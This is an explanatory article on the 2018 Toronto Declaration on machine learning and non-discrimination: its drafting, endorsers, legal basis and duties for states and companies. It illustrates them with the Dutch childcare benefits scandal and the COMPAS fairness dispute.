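# The Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning

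## How the declaration was written and who endorsed it

The Toronto Declaration is a 59-paragraph statement on machine learning and the right to equality. The human rights organisations Amnesty International and Access Now published it on 16 May 2018. Its drafters argue that human rights law on discrimination already applies when software makes or shapes a decision, and they explain what this means for governments and companies. The declaration is not a treaty or a law, and organisations that endorse it take on no legal duty.

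A machine learning system is software that derives its rules for sorting, scoring or predicting from data, rather than having a programmer write them by hand. Suppose an employer wants to rank job applicants and gives such a system ten years of applications, each marked with whether the person got the job. The system finds which features were associated with being hired and scores new applicants accordingly. If managers in those years tended to pass over women, features common in women's applications will lower the score, even if nobody at the company intended to discriminate. Deleting the entry for sex may not fix this, because other entries, such as a women's college or a gap in employment, carry some of the same information.

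Besides old decisions, paragraph 16 of Amnesty International and Access Now's *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, the declaration's final text, mentions unrepresentative datasets and goals that create "self-fulfilling markers of success" as sources of discrimination. For example, police software that treats arrests as success would send patrols to places with many past arrests, the patrols would make more arrests there, and the new figures would seem to confirm the forecast. In IGF's *The Toronto Declaration on machine learning* (2018), a workshop proposal for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the drafters listed the harms they had in mind, including criminal justice scores that discriminate against people of colour and facial recognition that works better on white men than on women of colour.

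International human rights law consists of the treaties by which states bind themselves to protect rights and the interpretations of the UN committees that monitor those treaties. The Toronto Declaration takes its definition of discrimination from one such committee, which in 1989 described it as a distinction, on a ground such as race or sex, with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Because it includes the words "or effect", this definition can cover the hiring system above even if its developers had no discriminatory purpose. Since the treaties bind states, the declaration refers to states' obligations but to companies' responsibility to respect rights.

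Amnesty campaigns on human rights generally and describes itself as a movement of 10 million people. Access Now works on digital rights, and since 2011 it has run RightsCon, a conference that began as the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference. According to Access Now's *Outcomes Report*, the Toronto conference, held from 16 to 18 May 2018, drew 2,520 participants from 118 countries. About half came from civil society, 18% from the private sector and under 7% from governments and intergovernmental bodies.

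### AI ethics in 2018

By the spring of 2018 engineers, universities and research institutes had put out a good many sets of principles for ethical AI. The drafters cite four in a footnote to the final text, all from the years 2016 to 2018:

- the Principles for Accountable Algorithms, with a "social impact statement" for algorithms, from FAT/ML, a research community working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning
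- *Ethically Aligned Design*, from an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE
- the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, which came out of the Université de Montréal
- the Asilomar AI Principles, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology

The drafters wrote that they wanted to complement this work, and relations seem to have been friendly. John Havens, who directed the IEEE initiative, took part in the drafting meeting and later endorsed the declaration as an individual.

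Sherif Elsayed-Ali, a senior Amnesty official who helped to shape the declaration, explained in August 2018 what he thought the existing principles lacked. In commentary reprinted in openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence*, he recalls that when Amnesty began to look at AI, it found academics and many businesses taking a real interest in ethics, which encouraged him. But human rights standards were largely missing from the discussion, and people usually mentioned them only in passing. He also objected to a view he had begun to hear, that AI ethics should depend on culture. He thought this would leave people with different levels of protection in different places, and that it made little sense for a technology that crosses borders so easily.

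Elsayed-Ali gives no count of documents, so this is an insider's impression. Access Now has since put the point more harshly, describing 2018 in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* as an "explosion" of "toothless" guidelines. Elsayed-Ali said the two groups began with equality, and left privacy and free expression for later, because discrimination was already causing a growing number of real problems.

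### The drafting

Policy staff at Amnesty International and Access Now wrote the original document in the spring of 2018. The organisations' *Authors* page on the declaration's website credits five lead drafters: Anna Bacciarelli and Joe Westby of Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvégi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick of Access Now. A seven-member steering committee helped to settle the scope and content. Four members came from other civil society groups: William Isaac from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Malavika Jayaram from Digital Asia Hub, Frederike Kaltheuner from Privacy International and Boye Adegoke from Paradigm Initiative Nigeria. The other three were Elsayed-Ali of Amnesty; Solon Barocas, who taught at Cornell; and Yasodara Córdova, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

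That makes twelve people, but Amnesty International's *The Toronto Declaration* (2021), a PDF of the final text, lists only eleven under "Drafting committee members" and omits Elsayed-Ali. He says the group also interviewed or talked with dozens of experts and consulted widely on the draft.

The last stage was a one-day meeting on 15 May 2018, the day before RightsCon opened, at the Toronto offices of the AI company Element AI. Access Now had announced the meeting in *Towards universal principles for promoting equality and protecting the right to non-discrimination*, which said the aim was to "finalise and adopt" the text and invited anyone who wanted to collaborate. The website names 32 people, including the organisers' staff, who discussed the main points and edited sections together. Facebook sent a privacy and public policy manager, and Element AI sent the head of its research group.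 A human rights officer from the UN Human Rights Office and a researcher from Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, also took part. UNESCO and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, were each represented only by an observer. Most of the others worked for advocacy groups or universities. One lead drafter (Westby) and three members of the steering committee (Córdova, Barocas and Isaac) are not among the 32.

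The organisers have described this gathering in different ways. In the launch press release, Access Now (2018) mentioned experts from civil society, the public sector and academia. Amnesty International Canada's *Human rights for the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) also includes technology companies. The workshop proposal to the IGF describes the declaration as the product of joint work "between industry, government, civil society and academia". That last description seems overstated. Two of the 32 participants worked for technology companies and one for a national government, and their recorded contribution was a day spent editing a draft that Amnesty and Access Now had prepared.

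The launch followed at noon the next day, at the opening of RightsCon. According to IT World Canada's *RightsCon report*, the organisers planned to have a final version by the end of the month and hoped there would also be guidelines for developers and data scientists. Supporters thought the United Nations could adopt the declaration. "It's not as though we just invented something," Dinah PoKempner, general counsel of Human Rights Watch, told a session. She said much of the wording came from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty many countries had already accepted.

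### Launch text and final text

The version that most people cite today differs from the one the organisers released on 16 May 2018. The launch text is still on the Internet Governance Forum's website as Amnesty International and Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration*, in a file with "final" in its name even though the text was later edited. The two versions can be distinguished by their titles, since the launch text has "the rights to equality and non-discrimination" where the final text has "the right". The only date on the final text is 16 May 2018, so it doesn't show when the edit was made.

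The launch text has 56 numbered paragraphs and the final text has 59. The editors numbered a previously unnumbered paragraph at the end of the preamble, split three long paragraphs in two and cut one, which changed nearly every paragraph's number. References from 2018 can therefore mislead readers of the final text. Paragraph 48, for example, covers what companies should disclose in the launch text, but when they should not deploy a system in the final text.

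The final preamble expresses more concern about the technology than the launch version did. The launch text opens with a call to examine "the positive and negative implications of these technologies", and the final text with a call to examine "the impact of this technology on human rights". The drafters first gave equal weight to the potential for good and the potential to discriminate, but in the final text they acknowledge the good and are "increasingly concerned" about the discrimination. They also became more polite to the people writing ethics principles, removing the scornful quotation marks around "ethics" in the second paragraph and adding the footnote to the four ethics documents.

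Further on, some edits changed what the drafters demand.

| Subject | Launch text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination that prevention has not stopped | It "should be mitigated" (paragraph 13) | The system "should be interrogated and harms addressed immediately" (14) |
| A risk too high or impossible to reduce | Companies "should consider not deploying" the system (45) | Companies "should not deploy" it in that context (48) |
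| Programmes for diversity in science and engineering | They "serve as ends in themselves" (33) | They "do not serve as ends in themselves" (37) |
| What states should do about discriminatory harm | Penalties and sanctions for bodies that failed to act (53d) | Remedies for victims, which can include compensation and sanctions (56d) |
| Closing appeal | Uphold human rights duties, "in particular to avoid discrimination" (54) | Avoid discrimination "where possible" (57) |

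The change on deployment matters most for companies, because a firm could comply with the launch text by considering the matter and then deploying the system anyway. The change on remedies shifts the emphasis from punishing the body at fault to repairing the harm, which may now include sanctions. Some edits made the text less strict. The final version adds the qualification "where possible" to the closing appeal, and the editors cut the paragraph that gave public bodies developing machine learning the same responsibilities as companies. The final preamble also omits the right to life, which the launch text includes among the other rights at stake.

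Some organisations endorsed the declaration before these edits, including the Center for Human Rights Science at Carnegie Mellon University, whose Enrique Piracés had been at the drafting meeting. Piracés and Aronson (2018), in *CHRS Endorses the "Toronto Declaration" on Equality and Non-Discrimination*, gave the center's reasons on 23 May. They thought the human rights community was too inclined to see AI as a dystopia, and they were pleased that the declaration also recognised its benefits. The passage they quoted urges states and private actors to promote the technology to help people exercise their rights. The editors narrowed this passage in the final text, so that states and companies should promote machine learning "where" it helps people exercise their rights, and states alone should promote the right to enjoy scientific progress.

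### The endorsers

Two organisations besides the authors had endorsed the declaration at its launch: Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia. Both had sent someone to the drafting meeting. In *Toronto Declaration* (2018), a note from that July, Human Rights Watch explained that ethics had been discussed plenty and that the declaration emphasised human rights law, which exists to provide remedies for people who suffer harm. It added that more work was needed on the other rights that AI affects.

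Access Now's launch page, *The Toronto Declaration* (2018), invites any "organisation, company or government" to endorse the declaration, and the press release expressed the hope that civil society, the private sector and states would all eventually adopt it. Elsayed-Ali wrote in openDemocracy that broad support from civil society would signal to technology companies that people expected them to endorse it too.

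By April 2024 the list that Amnesty International and Access Now keep on the declaration's website had 33 entries:

- **Civil society, 24 entries.** These include the two authors, Article 19, AlgorithmWatch, Big Brother Watch, the Web Foundation, WITNESS and the AI Now Institute at New York University.
- **Academia, 3 entries.** Carnegie Mellon's Center for Human Rights Science is one, and the other two are a project and a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa.
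- **Tech sector, no entries.** The heading stands on the page with nothing under it.
- **Individuals, 6 entries.** Havens is among them, as are Mathias Risse of Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy and the international lawyer Douwe Korff.

Twelve of the 33 organisations and people who endorsed the declaration had taken part in the drafting meeting, so by this measure its reach beyond its makers was modest. Some participants are not on the list of endorsers, including Facebook, Element AI and Global Affairs Canada. Privacy International and Digital Asia Hub are also absent, although both had members on the steering committee.

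No state appears on the list of endorsers. The list includes the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich" under civil society, but Užupis is a neighbourhood of Vilnius whose residents playfully declared it a republic, and no government recognises it. Canada's heritage minister, Mélanie Joly, spoke at the opening of RightsCon. In a report by The Verge that the German Chapter of the ACM reprinted, she called transparency of algorithms "really important", which supports one of the declaration's aims but does not endorse the declaration itself. There is no sign of a later change. As of August 2026, the declaration's home page describes the endorsers as "civil society and research groups" and names no company or government. None of the headlines in Access Now's *Toronto Declaration*, an archive of its posts on the subject from 2018 to 2020, announces a change either.

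Companies do sign some similar declarations. The Montreal Declaration's page *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* listed 306 signatories in April 2026, including private firms, though that document is a set of ethical principles and makes different demands. No company has publicly given a reason for not signing the Toronto Declaration. The closest thing to a company position dates from launch day, when Steve Crown, a vice president and deputy general counsel at Microsoft, told IT World Canada that the declaration was a "hugely important step" and that Microsoft did not want to see "pre-emptive regulation" before people understood how to use existing legal tools. The report does not record him saying whether Microsoft would endorse the declaration.

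## The legal argument and what it requires of states

The drafters' legal argument starts from treaties that never mention computers and ends with duties for any government that uses machine learning. It has four steps:

1. Discrimination includes distinctions that impair equal rights in effect, whatever their purpose (paragraph 13).
2. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits discrimination in "any field regulated and protected by public authorities" (28).
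3. Public authorities use machine learning in such fields, including criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and housing (27), so the prohibition covers what they do with it.
4. A state keeps its obligations when it buys a system from a contractor or runs one with a private partner (25 and 34).

Anyone who accepts the first two steps will find it hard to reject the others, since a ministry that is barred from discriminating is still barred when it uses software. What counts as discrimination is more open to disagreement.

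### The definition of discrimination

The Covenant does not define discrimination, so the Toronto Declaration takes its definition from General Comment 18 by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant. The Committee borrowed the wording from two narrower treaties, one on racial discrimination and one on discrimination against women, and extended it to every ground the Covenant lists, including the open-ended "other status".

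A general comment is an expert interpretation, so a government can dispute it more easily than a treaty. For race and sex, however, the treaties themselves contain the word "effect". The UN committee on racial discrimination has confirmed, in a text reprinted in *General Comments and Recommendations*, that either purpose or effect is enough for a breach.

In General Comment 18, the Committee also treats Article 26 as a separate right that applies even where no other Covenant right is involved. The Covenant does not oblige a state to help parents pay for childcare, for example, but a state that chooses to do so must not discriminate in how it runs the scheme.

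The Toronto Declaration cites the General Comment for the definition of discrimination and for Article 26, but leaves out the comment's last paragraph, where the Committee explains that a difference in treatment is not discrimination if the criteria are "reasonable and objective" and the aim is legitimate under the Covenant. This seems a serious omission, because any system that scores people treats them differently. *Human rights and AI*, a page on the declaration's own website, says that machine learning systems "are designed to discriminate, in some respects".

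Suppose a tax office checks late filers more often than other people, and late filers disproportionately belong to one ethnic group. Under the General Comment, a lawyer would ask whether lateness is a reasonable and objective criterion for choosing whom to check. The declaration offers no method for answering this question and no figure for how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

### Human rights law and ethics principles

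The Toronto Declaration favors human rights law over ethical principles mainly because such principles are, according to its website, "not universal, measurable or enforceable". The website describes human rights as "ethics codified with law". This implies that human rights law is universal, measurable and enforceable, a strong claim that holds up better for some of these qualities than for others.

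A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, even though human rights law is meant to be universal. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, gives people a right to know the reasoning behind automated decisions about them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on a Dutch benefits scandal, the Netherlands had signed the convention nearly three years earlier but had still not ratified it.

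The claim looks weak on measurability. A court can use the UN definition to identify discrimination, but the definition contains no threshold that an engineer could use to check whether a system passes. It would be easier to measure a system against an ethics document that set a numerical limit on error rates.

The claim about enforcement is the strongest of the three, because people can take a state to court over its treaty obligations but not over a set of ethics principles. In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that combed public records for people whose profiles suggested fraud. Privacy groups, a trade union federation and several individuals had brought the case (DutchNews.nl, 2020). The judges found that SyRI conflicted with the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and that it could lead to discrimination. Because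 the right it breached was privacy, the ruling is weaker evidence for what equality law can do.

Enforcement is also uneven. The Human Rights Committee relies heavily on reports that states write about themselves, and complained in General Comment 18 that these often cited equality laws without showing whether discrimination occurred in practice. Even a court victory may change little. In 2023 an appeal court in The Hague ruled that border police may not use skin colour as a basis for identity checks. According to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026), the government concluded that the ruling applied only to that case and not to data-driven profiling in general.

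Another objection is that the treaties bind states, while companies build most machine learning systems. The Toronto Declaration says states must protect people from discrimination by companies, "including through binding laws" (24). It cites the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which holds that the measures states adopt should include legislation (39). This answer is good but incomplete. If a parliament passes no such law, the state may be in breach, but a rejected job applicant still has no statute to use against the employer. The Declaration also assigns companies their own responsibility, based on the UN Guiding Principles, which are not binding.

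Amnesty International conceded in 2021 that no binding international human rights standards explicitly covered algorithmic decision-making, and called on states to adopt some. This is consistent with the declaration, whose drafters also wanted regulation, but it suggests that existing law is more useful for condemning a discriminatory system than for guiding officials on how to build or buy a fair one.

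### The duties of states

Paragraphs 22 to 41 of the Toronto Declaration set out duties based on its legal argument. The declaration uses different verbs for different duties, and the choice of verb affects how much a government could be said to have neglected.

| Subject | Mandatory wording | "Should" or "may include" |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks (31) | States must "thoroughly investigate" systems before use and throughout their life | This may include impact assessments, trials before release, live audits and disclosure of known limitations |
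| Transparency and accountability (32) | States must ensure accountability and "maximum possible transparency", including explainability | They should disclose where they use machine learning, choose auditable systems and avoid black-box systems |
| Oversight (33) | States must take steps to make officials aware of the risks | They should hire diversely, train staff, create independent oversight and ensure due process |
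| Procurement (34 and 35) | States must not give up their own obligations when they rely on contractors | They should keep control over how the system is used and require human rights due diligence from the supplier |
| Promoting equality (36 and 37) | States "have a duty" to take proactive measures against discrimination | They should invest in research on reducing harm |
| Regulating companies (38 to 41) | States have a duty to protect people from discrimination by companies, and must guarantee access to effective remedy | They should regulate private use of machine learning where it risks discrimination |

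Most of the Declaration's "musts" are general, and most of the steps an outsider could check come under "should" or "may include". A ministry could skip the impact assessment and argue that it had investigated its system in some other way. A critic could reply by citing paragraph 30, which introduces the first three rows with "States must take the following steps". The Declaration does not settle which reading is right.

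Some of the optional steps are demanding. Under paragraph 31, mitigating risks may include giving affected groups "decision-making power" in the design, testing and review of a system, which goes well beyond consulting them. For impact assessments, the Declaration cites in a footnote the AI Now Institute's method and the data protection assessment that EU law already requires. In 2021 Amnesty International went further, arguing that human rights impact assessments should be compulsory and that the EU assessment was inadequate for this purpose because it covers only the processing of personal data, not the social conditions in which officials use a system.

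Under the procurement duties, a city that buys a scoring tool cannot defend itself by blaming a supplier who refuses to explain it. The city should have secured enough control in the contract. On equality, the Declaration calls diversity programmes in science and engineering one of the most important priorities for states, although it claims only that they "may help" against discriminatory outcomes.

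The strictest sentence is in paragraph 29, which requires states to "refrain altogether" from using tools that discriminate or lead to discriminatory outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 57, the closing appeal, to which the editors added "where possible". Paragraph 29 is the better guide to what states owe, because it is part of the statement of their duties and Article 26 contains no "where possible", though a government's lawyer would presumably quote paragraph 57. The law's flexibility comes from allowing differences in treatment that are justified by reasonable and objective criteria, and this test does not depend on how difficult a difference would be to avoid.

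### The rule on black-box systems

Under paragraph 32(c), states should avoid "black box systems" that cannot meet meaningful standards of accountability and transparency, and should not use them at all in high-risk contexts. In Amnesty International's version of the text, the footnote to this rule cites the AI Now Institute's 2017 report.

The test is whether anyone can examine a system well enough to hold someone to account, whatever technique the system uses. This test would exclude a large neural network from benefit decisions if nobody could work out why it gave a family a high score. It would also exclude a simple points table that a supplier kept secret from auditors. But a complicated model might be acceptable if independent reviewers could test it thoroughly and officials could give each person the real reasons for a decision.

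The Toronto Declaration leaves governments a lot of discretion because it does not define "high-risk contexts" or explain how much insight is "meaningful". Paragraph 27 does name courts, healthcare, welfare and housing among the areas where the risk may be high. Amnesty International itself has used the term "black box" inconsistently. The glossary of its 2021 report describes a system whose inputs and outputs are visible to outsiders but whose workings are not, while in the main text, the inputs are hidden too. The report also proposes a ban that the declaration lacks, on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that have legal effect or a major impact on people.

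### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch government reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the final amount later, so honest families can end up owing money. From 2013 the tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International reconstructed how the model worked from a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and from parliamentary and ministerial documents.

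Developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It used several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Each was worth one or more points, which the model added into a score. The authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who did not learn why the score was high.

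Suppose two mothers have the same income, nursery and paperwork, but only one is a Dutch citizen. The non-citizen gets a higher risk score. If that takes her over the cut-off, the authorities suspend her payments and investigate her, although she is just as entitled to the money.

Many families faced years of trouble as a result. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid because of one missing signature. They refused instalment plans to parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, assuming they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. People lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and by June of that year 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

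Amnesty International acknowledges that the model did not cause all of this. Harsh rules and rigid officials caused much of the damage, and the report contains no estimate of how many families officials investigated because of the citizenship factor. Officials also used nationality in manual searches. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

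In its replies to Amnesty, the government disputed that it had discriminated. It argued that a yes/no question about citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, and that the regulator had not shown that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality. Amnesty answered that the model treated equally entitled people differently before any official looked at the file, which is discrimination under a definition that includes effects. Amnesty's answer seems right, and the regulator had also found the processing unlawful and discriminatory on the basis of nationality. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, according to a press article reprinted in testimony to the Maryland General Assembly.

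Amnesty's further claim, that the model amounted to racial profiling, is more open to dispute. The regulator considered that nationality is not generally a direct proxy for ethnicity. Amnesty replied that treating foreigners as more likely to commit fraud rests on assumptions about ethnic groups. It accepted that a state may sometimes consider nationality when deciding who qualifies for a benefit, but saw no reasonable and objective justification for using it to predict fraud.

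The model dates from 2013, so the duties the Netherlands breached in its early years were existing treaty duties, which the Toronto Declaration restated in 2018. Amnesty International cites the declaration for several of these duties, and its findings closely match the declaration's paragraphs.

**Discriminatory tools (29).** The authorities scored people partly on citizenship without adequate justification, so they should not have used the model in that form.

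**Identifying risks (31).** They carried out no human rights impact assessment. Even a basic one would probably have revealed the problem without advanced statistics, because citizenship was an explicit factor.

**Transparency (32).** Parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them, and the regulator did not publicly establish until July 2020 that nationality played a part. EU data protection law helped little. As Amnesty reads it, the law gave families whom the system approved automatically a right to meaningful information about the system's logic, but not families whose cases went to a civil servant, because a human was then involved. Paragraph 32(a) of the Declaration makes no exception for human involvement.

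**Black-box systems (32c).** This is a very clear case for the rule, because the civil servants who reviewed applications could not see the reasons for a score, and poor families depended on the benefits system.

**Oversight (33).** The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authorities in 2017, but his recommendations were not binding and the government ignored them. The Data Protection Authority could issue binding decisions, but it began investigating only in 2019, two years after parents had raised concerns. It said the tax authorities had repeatedly misled it.

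**Promoting equality (36).** In January 2021 Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte declined to rule out the use of nationality in risk profiles, saying there might be an objective justification. The justice ministry held that nationality was permissible if it was not the only factor. That position is hard to reconcile with the definition of racial profiling used by the UN committee on racial discrimination, which covers relying on national or ethnic origin "to any degree".

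Amnesty's account includes no contractor, so the case does not test the procurement duties. On remedy (41), the government promised victims at least €30,000 each, but its compensation scheme did not cover discrimination by the model itself.

### The Netherlands in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch government still uses risk profiling. In July 2024 the Data Protection Authority warned that "very little has changed" since the scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). By then a second case had come to light. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* describes how the student finance agency DUO selected students for fraud checks between 2012 and 2023 with a system that discriminated by race and socio-economic status. In 2025 a scientific council that advises the police reported that police also increasingly relied on large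 datasets in their work, according to NL Times.

The strongest official criticism came in May 2026 from the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government had set up after the childcare scandal. It called for an end to current data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, a professor of AI who co-chaired the inquiry, told UvA (2026), his university's website, that random checks are at least as effective, though he did not name the research behind this. He said that if the government still wants to use profiling, it must first show that profiling works and does not discriminate. This is stricter than paragraph 31, which requires a state to investigate a system but not to prove that it is useful.

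The commission's final report followed in June. According to NL Times (2026), it advised the government to move from avoiding discrimination to actively preventing it, which is close to the duty in paragraph 36. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reported that the commission repeated its advice to stop data-driven profiling in public services.

Ministers have been reluctant to make safeguards compulsory. In 2021 they answered Amnesty's criticism by pointing to voluntary guidance for public bodies. DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the home affairs minister ruled out making the commission's discrimination test compulsory, despite a parliamentary motion that all public service providers should use it. The test is a self-assessment, so even a compulsory version would fall short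 of the independent oversight in paragraph 33.

Redress for the families is further along but incomplete. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases by the end of 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report on a site that republishes parliamentary documents. Many parents are still waiting for compensation for additional losses. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675. In an October letter to parliament, published as 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the government said its target of making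 every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 was at risk.

Children have had to fight separately. The authorities had promised to review the files of all the children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for the time being. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. On 3 December, three members of parliament questioned the responsible minister about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

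## What it requires of companies, and redress for those harmed

The Toronto Declaration bases what it asks of companies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Because the Principles are not a treaty, they give companies a "responsibility" rather than a legal obligation. A company that ignores them may lose customers or face criticism, but it breaks no law unless a statute imposes the same duty.

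The responsibility is nevertheless broad. According to Amnesty International's briefing on generative AI, *Violations in the Shell* (2026), companies should respect all human rights wherever they operate, even where local law requires less. They should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through a business partner.

This last point matters because many developers sell their systems to others. Suppose a landlord buys a tenant-scoring tool and uses it to keep out immigrants. The developer did not choose the tenants, but under the Principles it should use whatever leverage it has over the landlord, such as the terms of the licence, to stop this. If that fails, it should end the relationship.

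### What has become binding since 2018

The European Union made human rights due diligence compulsory for some companies in 2024, then narrowed the law before any company had to comply. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)*, since March 2026 the directive has covered only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, about 2,900 in all. The amendments also deleted an EU-wide rule on civil liability, so whether victims can sue will depend more on national law. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into their own laws.

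A start-up that sells hiring software would fall outside the directive, no matter how many applicants its software scored. The EU's AI Act is closer to the declaration's subject because it regulates AI systems based on how they are used. Its high-risk uses include employment, education and law enforcement, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses as well. Under amendments in force since July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

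As of December 2026, neither law yet requires the hiring company to take the steps the Toronto Declaration recommends. Older equality and data protection laws, which the Declaration mentions in paragraph 40, already apply to the company.

### The three steps of due diligence

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. Paragraphs 42 to 51 adapt it to machine learning in three steps.

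The company begins by looking for direct and indirect discrimination (paragraph 45). Hiring software discriminates directly if it deducts points because an applicant is a woman. It may discriminate indirectly if it deducts points for a gap in employment, which looks neutral but puts women at a disadvantage if they take more career breaks. Under paragraph 46, the company should check for unrepresentative data and data that reflects past discrimination. It should also consult affected groups and independent experts.

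A company can't easily compare results for men and women, or for ethnic groups, unless it knows who belongs to which group. The Declaration accepts in paragraph 19 that collecting data can help against discrimination, but calls for extra protection for groups that it could put at risk. The EU has since moved somewhat in favour of collection. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

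Next the company should prevent the harm it has found (47). It should correct for discrimination in the model, the choice of training data and the system's effects, and build a diverse development team. If a system carries a significant risk of human rights abuses, the company should submit it to an independent third-party audit. The Declaration does not specify whether the public may read the audit, or who chooses or pays the auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

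Paragraph 49 of the Declaration calls for regular checks and real-time auditing to prevent discrimination after a system is launched, partly because of feedback loops. Such a loop could arise if a developer retrained selection software on the people it had helped to select.

Finally, the company should disclose how it looked for risks, which risks it found and what it did about them (51). The disclosure "may include" known instances of discrimination and, where there is a risk of discrimination, technical specifications with samples of the training data and details of its source. This is one of the more demanding ideas in the declaration, which does not explain how to reconcile it with privacy. The hiring company would have to remove names and other identifying details from real job applications before publishing them, and that might remove some of the information an outsider would need to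 spot the bias.

### The rule against deployment

Under paragraph 48, a company should not deploy a system in a given context if the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to mitigate. The rule covers only deployment "in that context", so a company might have to keep its software out of hiring decisions, for instance, but could still sell it for sorting invoices.

The Toronto Declaration does not say who decides that a risk is too high, but paragraph 45 makes the company responsible for assessing risk. This is a weak point, because a company that judges the risk too high loses the sale. Auditors, public disclosure and the regulation that paragraph 40 asks for could all check the company's decision, but none of them gives an outsider a veto.

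The Toronto Declaration also does not set a threshold. The UN Guiding Principles help a little, because they define severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. By that standard, a wrongful night in jail is worse than an irrelevant advertisement, but honest companies could still disagree about most cases in between.

A legislature can avoid the problem by deciding for all developers which systems are too risky. According to AKOS, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent since 2 December 2026, regardless of how a developer judges the risk. Paragraph 48 of the Declaration is most useful for the many systems that no legislature has considered.

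### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

The Toronto Declaration urges caution about machine learning in the justice system and cites in a footnote *Machine Bias*, a 2016 article by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. The article is about COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe sold to courts and other agencies to predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the scores from before trial, when the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release, and matched them to criminal records. COMPAS rates people from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. It then checked whether each person was arrested for a new offence within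 two years. The final comparison covered 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a higher-risk score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

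The top row is calculated from ProPublica's counts, and the other three are its published rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score from COMPAS. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black defendants who did to get a low score.

Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a score meant the same thing for both groups. The bottom row of the table gives this some support, since about 60% of defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again, whatever their race. Critics went further in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in the journal *Federal Probation*, arguing that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased.

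Each side could point to a real kind of fairness, but a tool generally can't achieve both kinds when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups and flags some of them as likely to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People who will not | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but will not | 10 | 4 |
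| Chance that a flagged person reoffends | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

People flagged by the tool are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool catches 80% of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

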